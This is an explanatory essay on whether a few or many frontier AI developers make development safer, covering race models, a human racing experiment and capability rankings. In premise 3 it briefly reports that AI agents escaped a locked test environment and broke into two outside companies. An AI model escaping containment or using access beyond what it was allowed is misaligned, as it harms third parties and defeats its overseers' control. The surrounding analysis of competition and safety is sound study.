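# Few large AI developers or many small ones: how industry structure affects safety

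## The question and the field today

The number of companies building the most capable AI systems, and the relationships between those companies, affect how carefully they build them. Researchers, company founders and officials disagree about the direction of the effect. Some want a few careful developers to do the work, because they expect every extra competitor to make the others rush. Others want many developers working in the open, because they distrust a small group with so much power and so little outside inspection. Both sides are arguing about whether safety standards can survive competition, and how far the motives of the people in charge can protect those standards.

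A *frontier developer* is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. That level keeps rising, so a model that put its developer at the frontier in 2024 would leave it far behind today. A *safety norm* is a practice that developers expect of one another, whether or not a law requires it. The standard example is testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Another is publishing a plan for managing the risks of future models. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a plan in 2025. Most of these measures are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law.

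A *race to the bottom* is a process in which each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others do or might, until all have less safety than each would prefer. Suppose three pizza shops on one street deliver within forty minutes. One promises thirty, and its riders start running red lights to arrive on time. The other two lose orders until they promise thirty as well. Each shop ends up with roughly the customers it began with, but the riders and everyone else on the road are in more danger. All three owners would like to return to forty minutes, but any who did so alone would lose orders. A *common rule*, here a limit set by the town that binds all three shops at once, would let them return together. If enough customers chose the shop with the safest riders, the owners would instead compete on safety, which is a *race to the top*.

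More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They wrote that no laboratory can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The petition reflects the views of people who chose to sign it, and it doesn't measure how much that pressure has reduced safety work.

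### Number, size, lead and openness

The phrase "a few large developers or many small ones" already mixes two things, and the wider debate mixes in two more.

The number of developers is the simplest feature of industry structure, though the count depends on how far a company can fall behind the best model and still be included. Company size is a separate feature, since a field could consist of nine giants or three small laboratories. A large company has more money for testing and more to lose from a scandal than a small one. Separate companies are also not always fully independent. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, found that the most advanced developers all had ties to large technology companies. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had also invested in a rival, Anthropic.

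The *lead*, meaning how far the first developer is ahead of the second in time or capability, may matter more than the number of developers. A company that is a year ahead can spend three months on tests and still finish first, while one that is three weeks ahead can't, even if it has only one rival.

Openness is how much a developer lets outsiders see and use. It ranges from selling access to a model while keeping everything else private to releasing *open weights*, trained parameters that anyone can download, run and change. The number of developers does not determine how open they are, since a lone developer could publish everything and twenty could work in secret. A single company can also release some models openly and keep others closed. OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, released an open-weight model in August 2025. Alibaba has released many open models, but according to TecAdmin's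 *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), it kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private when it launched the model in November 2026.

### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table shows the score of a leading model from each of nine companies, using Epoch AI's data to June 2026, alongside a more recent model from the same company.

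| Company | Country | ECI score, data to June 2026 | A model from autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | United States | 161.0 (Claude Fable 5) | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google | United States | 155.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Meta | United States | 154.6 (Muse Spark) | Muse Wonder |
| Alibaba | China | 153.2 (Qwen3.7-Max) | Qwen4-Max |
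| Z.ai | China | 152.7 (GLM-5.2) | GLM-5.3 |
| Moonshot | China | 151.4 (Kimi K2.6) | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek | China | 149.7 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| xAI | United States | 148.9 (Grok 4.3 Beta) | Grok 4.7 |

Points on this scale convert roughly into time. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the whole table spans less than eleven months of progress. In June, two companies were within three points of the top score and nine were within a year's progress of it. Much of the disagreement over whether the field is already concentrated comes from where people set this cut-off for frontier developers.

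Google had caught up by October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. That three-point gap equals two to three months of progress at the recent pace. The conversion is crude because the frontier moves in jumps. In 2026, the gap between the best open and closed models averaged eight points, which Epoch AI dates at four months, while the trend line would give seven. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158 to 170, nearly as wide as the gap between first and last place in the table. The leader also changes with the subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, ranked Astra first in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

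All three companies released new flagships in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names those two models as the new leaders of the ECI. The same two lead a separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second at 62, up from its predecessor's 57, and Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Part of Anthropic's lead comes from the most expensive setting. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 scores 62 at the next setting down, level with its competitors.

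Meta's rank depends on the measure used. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Wonder was nine points behind Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index in late October. Yet it came third in mid-November on Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, lists only Google, Meta and Anthropic models in Arena's overall top ten, so OpenAI has none. The site itself warns that the votes record what users like rather than what a model can do.

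Chinese companies form a second group close behind. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. American models still held first place in the October and November figures. The gap can look small to users. The best Chinese model on Arena's overall list, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 39 points below the leader. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

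No European company is in this group. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Epoch AI counts its models as American because Google owns it. Mistral AI in Paris, the best-known European developer of general-purpose models, does not hold a leading place in any of the three rankings.

AI models now hold first place on the ECI only briefly. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest leader, OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Since February 2024 the top model has changed 17 times, with a median lead of about seven weeks, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports from Epoch AI's data. That count is by model, so it overstates the turnover among companies. For instance, OpenAI kept the lead when its o3-pro overtook its o3.

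Still, the lead did pass between companies in the autumn. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 58 when Artificial Analysis (2026) relaunched it on 27 October. Google took first place the next day with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and Anthropic took it back less than two weeks later.

### The argument for a concentrated field

A field is *concentrated* if a few organisations do the frontier work and *fragmented* if many do. The case for concentration has seven premises, which its supporters rarely set out all together. Some are much easier to defend than others.

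1. Safety costs speed. Testing and security work take staff, computing power and time. When Carbon reached the top of the index in October, Google had given it only to selected users, starting with people who defend computer systems against attack. The general release followed on 10 November, one day after Anthropic had released the model that beat it. The delay may not have cost Google a single customer, but a careful release used up the whole of its lead.

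2. Arriving first pays. The *prize* is what a developer gains by getting there before its rivals, over and above the value of the technology itself. Vipra and Korinek judged first-mover advantages in this market to be high, provided that the first mover keeps investing. A lead of seven weeks does not look like much of a prize. The premise is stronger for anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development, since a small lead might then grow until nobody could close it. In June 2026, Axios reports, Anthropic warned that AI systems might be getting close to developing the next generation of AI with no real supervision by people.

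3. Harm is shared. One developer's failure damages its rivals and the public as well as itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. A company deciding how much to spend on containment feels its own losses in full. It feels other people's only as far as the courts, its customers or its conscience make it.

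4. So more rivals means less safety from each. A developer with no competitor can delay a release and lose little. Give it competitors, and each week of testing puts the prize at risk, while much of the benefit of the testing goes to others. Vipra and Korinek make the point cautiously: concentration may let producers take fuller account of safety risks in their own decisions, because competition might push them to release sooner and spend less on safety research. This explains why a developer with a rival would be less careful than one without. It does not yet show that a ninth developer makes matters worse than eight did.

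5. Few can agree where many cannot. If no company can slow down alone, the remedy is a common rule, and somebody has to negotiate it and check that the others comply. Three companies make three pairs that must trust each other; nine make thirty-six.

6. Cautious people can hold the few places. This premise concerns character, where the earlier ones concern incentives, and without it a small field might just be a small group of reckless companies. It relies on the *idealistic developer*, one whose stated mission or legal structure puts safety or public benefit above profit. The term describes the claim and does not vouch for it. In 2023, for example, a nonprofit held the majority of OpenAI's commercial arm and capped what investors could earn. The cap on Microsoft's return was reportedly a hundred times its investment, and Vipra and Korinek concluded that a limit so far from being reached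 left the profit motive in place.

7. The field can stay small. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, and running it for one more customer costs very little. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected the top of the market to tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one producer can serve more cheaply than several. If they are right, concentration needs little help from anyone. If they are wrong, somebody has to keep newcomers out, while open models follow within months.

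Anyone who accepts all seven premises should want few frontier developers, discourage new ones, and try to ensure that careful people run those that exist. A reader who doubts that rivalry makes companies careless could still prefer a small field because three companies can reach an agreement that thirty could not. The last premise is harder to do without, since advice to keep the field small is useless if nobody can follow it. The argument is also in tension with itself, because a careful group that founds a company to hold one of the few places adds a competitor and so, by the argument's own reasoning, worsens the pressure it set out to relieve.

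The opposing position is that many organisations should develop advanced AI openly, releasing weights and research that outsiders can study and use. Its defenders see the small field itself as the danger, because a handful of companies would hold great power over everyone else and few people outside them could check what they were doing.

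## How rivalry lowers safety

The case for a concentrated field starts from three premises: safety work slows development, developers benefit from finishing first, and one developer's failure harms everyone. Together they suggest that competitors will cut corners on safety, but not how far they will go or which premise contributes most to the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned these premises into a small mathematical model, and much of the later work on AI races builds on that model or challenges it.

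### A race between teams

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a *capability*, which stands for its talent, money and equipment. Each also chooses a *safety level* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's *score* is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the first AI counts.

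In the model, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 minus its *enmity*, which measures how much it minds the rival's success. At enmity 0, it doesn't care who wins. At enmity 0.4, it regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*). At enmity 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Enmity also represents the size of the prize, so a company with no ill will towards its rivals can still have high enmity if it expects to lose its whole market to them.

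The model assumes all three premises, so it can show how much safety falls if they all hold, but not whether any of them is true.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and enmity is 0.5. The leader has a capability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.6, so the lead is 0.2. How much safety can the leader maintain without losing the race?

1. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − 0.2. It has to make up the whole lead by cutting precautions.
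2. If the runner-up overtakes, it gets its own chance of success, which is just under *s* − 0.2.
3. If it stays behind, it gets half of *s*: the chance that the leader succeeds, multiplied by 1 minus enmity.
4. Overtaking therefore pays when *s* − 0.2 is greater than 0.5*s*, which means when *s* is greater than 0.4.

The leader can raise its safety level to 0.4 without provoking a challenge, and it accepts a 60% chance of disaster to stay ahead. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can choose complete safety.

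Under this rule, the number of teams affects safety only indirectly, because a larger group is more likely to contain a close runner-up. A leader far ahead of ten other teams can take more precautions than a leader with one close rival.

If teams' capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. The capabilities of *n* teams divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 pieces, which by symmetry have the same average length, 1/(*n* + 1). The lead is the piece between the top two teams, so the average chance of disaster is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), which rises from 2/3 with two teams to 5/6 with five. The general formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive gives the same figures.

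A team with no rivals would choose complete safety and run no risk. The first rival therefore raises the risk from zero to 67%, and the next three together add only 17 percentage points. Most of the harm in this model comes from having any close competitor, though not all later models that vary the number of firms show this pattern.

These percentages depend on how much capability varies compared with how much of it complete safety uses up, so they are not forecasts. When capabilities range from 0 to 1, complete safety would use up all the capability of even the best possible team. If they range from 0 to 2, the risk with two teams falls from 67% to 42%, because skill, rather than cutting corners, decides more of the races. Halving enmity has exactly the same effect. With five teams, halving enmity lowers the risk from 83% to 67%, which almost exactly undoes the harm of adding three teams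 to the original two. Reducing the size of the prize could therefore make development safer without changing the number of developers.

Bova and colleagues followed up this possibility with a version in which firms promise in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the firms value those causes as highly as their own profits, effective enmity halves, with the result just described. The promise reduces risk less if they value the causes less. For example, if they regard the donated money as 40% as bad as a disaster, the risk with two teams falls only to 49%. The promise also takes effect only once every competitor has joined, which is a demanding condition.

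When a failure harms every team, the runner-up is readier to gamble, because staying behind does not protect it. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider failures that hurt only the team responsible, but the same four steps cover that case. A runner-up that stayed behind would keep its 0.5 whether or not the leader failed. Overtaking would then be worthwhile only if *s* − 0.2 were greater than 0.5, so the leader could choose a safety level of 0.7, instead of 0.4, without being overtaken. At enmity 1 the difference disappears, because the runner-up expects to get nothing from losing in either case.

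Roughly converted into time, the constraint could be tight. If complete safety took half a year and enmity were 1, a leader seven weeks ahead, the recent median lead at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, could do about a quarter of the safety work. A company that expected to lose only some customers by coming second would have a much lower enmity, and could do more of that work with the same lead.

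### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three settings: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's, as in the derivation above. The values in the table come from their formulas, with enmity set to 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, capability 0 to 1 | Five teams, capability 0 to 1 | Two teams, capability 0 to 2 | Five teams, capability 0 to 2 |
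|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in every column when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know its position has to choose one safety level for all the positions it might be in. If it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a new reason to gamble. But more knowledge doesn't always raise the risk. With two teams, a capability range of 0 to 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's.

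Adding a team sometimes lowers the risk, but only in one of the three settings, where each team knows its own capability and nothing about the others. In that setting, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this at enmity 0.5. By their formulas, five teams become safer than two once the capability range reaches about 3.8. By that point the risk is already down to about 5% with either number, so the exception offers little reassurance about a close and dangerous race.

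The result about ignorance also depends on the model's assumption that the teams choose once, at the same time, and can't react to what they see afterwards. Information lets them exploit a rival's position but not respond to a rival's restraint.

### How people behave in a race

Real decision-makers may not behave like calculating teams. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338; most of the others ran out of time. Software paired the participants at random, and each pair played two companies racing against each other.

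In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

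Only the winner, or players who tied for first place, risked losing all their earnings from the race. For a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, the probability of this loss was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. For a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds, it was half as high.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect 61 units each in the 10% treatment, 27 in the 60% treatment and 7 in the 90% treatment. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% treatment, and still chose it 56% of the time in each of the two higher-risk treatments.

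The researchers had announced in advance that they would compare the 60% and 90% treatments, and they found almost no difference. They later added the 10% treatment, whose participants took more risks than those in either of the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. Both differences were only just statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers had also expected people's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to influence how often they chose Unsafe, but the data didn't support this either.

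The rival's last move best predicted whether a player would choose Unsafe. In one of the main analyses, a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. But in another analysis, which gave each pair its own starting level of risk-taking, the odds rose by only about a third, and chance could more easily explain the difference. Some of the apparent copying may come from similar players being paired.

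The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, players who were one step further ahead had about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory and warn against interpreting them as causal.

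Every participant also had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show whether having a rival made people less careful or what effect more rivals would have. It didn't include shared harm either, since a player who lost the race was safe. It does suggest that people in a race respond more to a competitor's conduct than to the size of their own risk.

### Whether stopping alone makes sense

Many people describe the AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. One objection is that a developer who expects a catastrophe has no reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) side with this objection in *Against racing to AGI*, which is about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. They argue that racing raises the risk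 of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes safety research less likely to succeed. They also doubt that the winner would gain decisive power over the losers. They conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest, since cooperation offers much of the same protection at lower risk.

A simple example shows how far the objection applies. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 0, a catastrophe −4, and the outcome where nobody builds the system 0. If a developer builds alone with a 30% chance of catastrophe, its expected value is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so it does better to hold back if its rival does. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Cooperation is best for everyone, and each will cooperate if sure the others will. With these values, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance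 of catastrophe passes 20%.

Now suppose the rival will build anyway. Staying out has an expected value of −1.2, because the 30% chance of catastrophe remains. Joining gives an even chance of winning and, if the overall risk stays at 30%, an expected value of −0.85. That is still very bad, but it is better than staying out, so a developer that thinks the whole project is a mistake can have a selfish reason to take part.

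The answer changes again if joining makes the race more dangerous. If a second developer raises the risk from 30% to 40%, joining gives −1.3 and staying out is better. The break-even risk is just under 38%. Whether a developer should stop alone therefore depends on how much danger its own participation adds, not just on how high the overall risk is.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues is one reason to think the added danger could be large. In the earlier example, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.4 because the runner-up is still in the race, and the runner-up, which is going to lose, has an expected payoff of only 0.2. If the runner-up first withdrew visibly and permanently, the leader could choose complete safety, and the runner-up's payoff would rise to 0.5. The runner-up can't withdraw first in the model because everyone moves at the same time. A company would face the same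 problem if it could leave the race but couldn't prove that it had left.

### Racing at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, defends the bleaker view. His players are mainly rival states, and the first to deploy a very powerful AI takes almost everything. If the system fails, both players suffer the same ruin. The expected loss from ruin is therefore the same whether a player goes first or lets the other do so, and it cancels out of the decision.

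Suppose that deploying a system costs 10 and has a 50% chance of being safe, that a safe system is worth 100 to the player who deploys it, and that an unsafe one costs each player 200. The player who goes first can expect 50 − 100 − 10, or −60, while a player who waits as the other deploys can expect −100. Going first is therefore better than waiting, even though it is an expected loss. Under these assumptions, a player prefers to go first if a safe system is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than 220. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of ruin raises the upper limit to 420 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe doesn't deter players in this example and widens the range in which they deploy at an expected loss.

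He argues that a nuclear standoff works differently because a country that refrains from attacking can expect to survive. The more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. With the same numbers, the prize would have to exceed 220 before a country would strike first.

The problem is worse when a player believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and the rival's only 40%, the ruin terms no longer cancel. The difference is worth 20 to it, more than the whole cost of deployment, so it would rather deploy a worthless system first than let the rival go first. The more such a player fears catastrophe, the more eager it is to deploy first.

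This does not refute the objection, because Tan and the objectors make different assumptions about the rival. If neither player deploys, both get 0, which is far better than −60. Tan's players never compare deployment with that outcome, because he assumes the opponent is accelerating. He states this assumption when contrasting his work with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their players decide whether to start a race, while his are already in one. Together, the payoffs are those of a stag hunt, in which each player does best to hold back if the other will and to deploy otherwise.

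Each player has reason to assume that its rival will deploy. Suppose both expect the technology to become valuable enough, one day, for someone to deploy it at a profit. Each would want to deploy shortly before the other and, knowing that the other wants the same, would want to deploy a little earlier still. This reasoning makes it hard for them to trust each other to wait. Trust is more likely to hold if the loser keeps a decent share of the gains. In Tan's model, an equal split removes the reason to go first.

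### When a developer can pause and resume

In Tan's model, deployment is a single, irreversible step. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what that research can handle. Once it goes further, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

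The firms race when that chance is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and they keep to the pace of safety research. In between, either outcome is possible, so two pairs of firms in identical circumstances could behave in opposite ways. The firms in the model care only about profit. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier to sustain.

Suppose that two firms racing at full speed would each increase their profits by 30% a year, and that safety research moves at two-thirds of that speed, so that firms keeping pace with it would increase their profits by 20%. If the danger stays constant once the firms have passed the safe limit, both prefer to race as long as the chance of disaster is below roughly 10% a year. Below that level the firms face no dilemma, although the public, which gets none of the extra profit, may prefer that they slow down.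 Likewise, in the experiment's 10% treatment, two reckless players could expect slightly more than two careful ones.

At higher levels of danger, the leading firm can gain by pausing alone. The danger depends on how far the leader has gone beyond the safe limit, so the leader reduces it by stopping while safety research catches up. The follower keeps going for a while, but once it draws level, it has the same reason to avoid a disaster. The objection is most defensible when limited to cases like this, where stopping lowers the danger and the rival will respond to the danger too.

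Armstrong and colleagues found that teams took greater risks when they knew more about each other. But Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The two results are compatible because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's later model can respond to what they learn, while teams in the earlier model had already made their only choice.

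The size of the lead that monitoring reveals also matters. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival can't deploy for a long time, the leader in Tan's model can stop worrying about the race and weigh the risks of its own system. Revealing a short lead can make both sides more dangerous. If the player behind learns that the leader is about to finish, it may rush out an unsafe system before it loses everything.

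Ordinary competition between AI companies looks more like the setting Fudenberg and Koh describe. Companies release models every few weeks, watch each other closely and can delay the next release, and a company that comes second loses some customers but survives. Tan's setting would be a better match if one system could give its owner an irreversible advantage. Companies that expect AI to speed up its own development may believe they are approaching that point, and that belief would be enough to make them act as if they were.

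## Whether each added developer adds risk

A developer with one close rival has reasons to be less careful than a developer with none. The fourth premise of the case for concentration makes the stronger claim that every additional rival adds risk. Several companies already work near the frontier, so the practical question is whether a fourth or tenth developer would add risk. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, most of the added risk came from the first rival. Tan, Fudenberg and Koh, and the experiment with human players all dealt with pairs, so they can't settle the question.

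Two economics papers from 2026 vary the number of developers directly. Both find that a larger field is more dangerous, but they differ on what an additional developer changes. In one version of the second paper's model, individual developers eventually become slightly more careful as the field grows.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe but delays AGI. The industry's total resources are fixed, so each firm is smaller when there are more of them. In the model, as the number of firms grows, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

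A simple contest shows why splitting the pool has this effect. Suppose, as an illustration and not as their formula, that a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. With two equal firms, one that speeds up by 10% raises its chance from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of just under 5%. With six equal firms, the same effort raises a firm's chance from 16.7% to 18%, a gain of about 8%. The relative gain is larger because a firm's added chance comes from its rivals, who together hold five-sixths of the total when there are six firms but only half when there are two.

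Under this rule, each extra competitor makes speed more attractive, but later ones add little. The relative gain stays below 10% however many firms there are. The first rival brings it almost halfway to that limit, while going from eight firms to nine adds less than 0.2 percentage points.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda gives much the same reason for this as Tan, which is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part. In the newer model, though, the number of competitors can itself push an industry from a race worth winning into one that everybody would be better off without. The threshold depends on things that nobody has measured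 well, such as how much safety a given amount of money buys.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but its effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses once the number of firms passes the threshold. According to UChicago Harris, more resources reduce the risk when there are few firms, because a better-funded developer can afford more safety work alongside its work on capability. A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded field safer and a small one more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors, then supporting those that remain.

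In this model, a cautious public developer can in some circumstances reduce risk by entering the race, because it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages its private rivals to slow down. A private firm that can convincingly commit to going slower has a similar effect on its rivals, although *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. The fourth premise fails to distinguish entrants that want to win, which raise the risk in this model, from entrants that want to slow the race, which can lower it.

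### The price of a month's delay

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much safety a developer must gain before it will accept one more month of delay. His model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. If any one developer causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything they stood to gain.

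Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. The benefit of waiting is a reduction in *cumulative hazard*, the monthly danger of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 12% over a year, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. A developer accepts another month of delay if a month's wait by the whole industry would cut cumulative hazard by at least

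*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Gan calls this the hurdle. Its symbols have the following meanings:

- *N* is the number of developers.
- *r* is the cost of receiving the same money a month later, which he sets at 0.25%.
- *κ* (kappa) measures how much an early arrival improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. At his value of 0.075 a month, a one-year head start multiplies the odds against a given rival by about 2.5.
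- *π* (pi, here just a label) is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. Each developer keeps some value whoever wins, and he sets the prize at three times that amount. With three developers, the prize is 3 parts out of 6, so *π* is one half.

To illustrate the formula, suppose one of three evenly matched developers is considering waiting a month. It would lose 2.75% of what it can expect to gain, 0.25% from later income and 2.5% from a lower chance of winning the prize. But the wait would make only its own systems safer, and they carry a third of the industry's hazard. A wait that would cut the hazard by 6% if all three developers joined in would cut it by only 2% if one waited alone. To make up for the 2.75% loss, a month's wait would have to cut the hazard by three times that much, or 8.25%, if all three joined in.

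A common rule removes both obstacles, because if all three developers wait together, none loses ground to a rival and they weigh the full reduction in hazard. The only remaining cost is the 0.25% of later income, so the industry would accept any month of delay worth more than that. A lone developer would decide the same way, because the formula reduces to *r* when *N* is 1.

The table works the formula for fields of one to five developers and adds the outcomes in Gan's calibration.

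| Developers | Later income, *Nr* | Contest, *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or any number under a common rule | 0.25% | 0 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
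| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 11.3% | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

In Gan's model, the first rival adds 47 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, the second 22, the third 6 and the fourth nothing. The increases also shrink in the much simpler model of Armstrong and colleagues, but here part of the flattening comes from a ceiling. With four developers, 95% of computing power goes to research and 5% to safety. None is left for customers, so the developers can't go any faster. The hurdle keeps rising, so a fifth developer (the fourth rival) still adds pressure, but the model can't show its effect. Real companies need paying customers and would stop well before that point. Gan lists the omission of customer income from the developers' goals as one of the model's limits.

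These percentages are not forecasts. The 18-month length and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based the example on judgment. Gan then chose *κ* so that three competing developers would put half their computing power into research, which is the speed the example assumes. The 75% in the row for three developers is therefore an input, and the model calculates only the figures for other numbers of developers.

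The results depend heavily on *κ*, because the contest supplies 7.5 of the 8.25 points in the three-developer hurdle. If a head start mattered half as much, three developers would run a 49% risk, compared with 53% if one of the three were removed and the contest stayed the same. In this calibration, making first place less decisive therefore reduces risk slightly more than removing a competitor. Similarly, a smaller prize offset the risk from several extra teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

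Gan also refits the model to a lower danger, in which three competing developers have a 25% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule, which again gives the same answer as a lone developer, the probability is 3.8%, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. A competing developer now accepts a month's delay if it is worth at least 1.7%, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. Gan reports this case only for three developers, but the formula gives hurdles of about 1.1% for two and 2.25% for four, so each added developer still increases the pressure. Much weaker competition is enough to produce this race. By the same arithmetic, a year's head start improves the odds against a rival by only about 12%, which is modest for a technology market.

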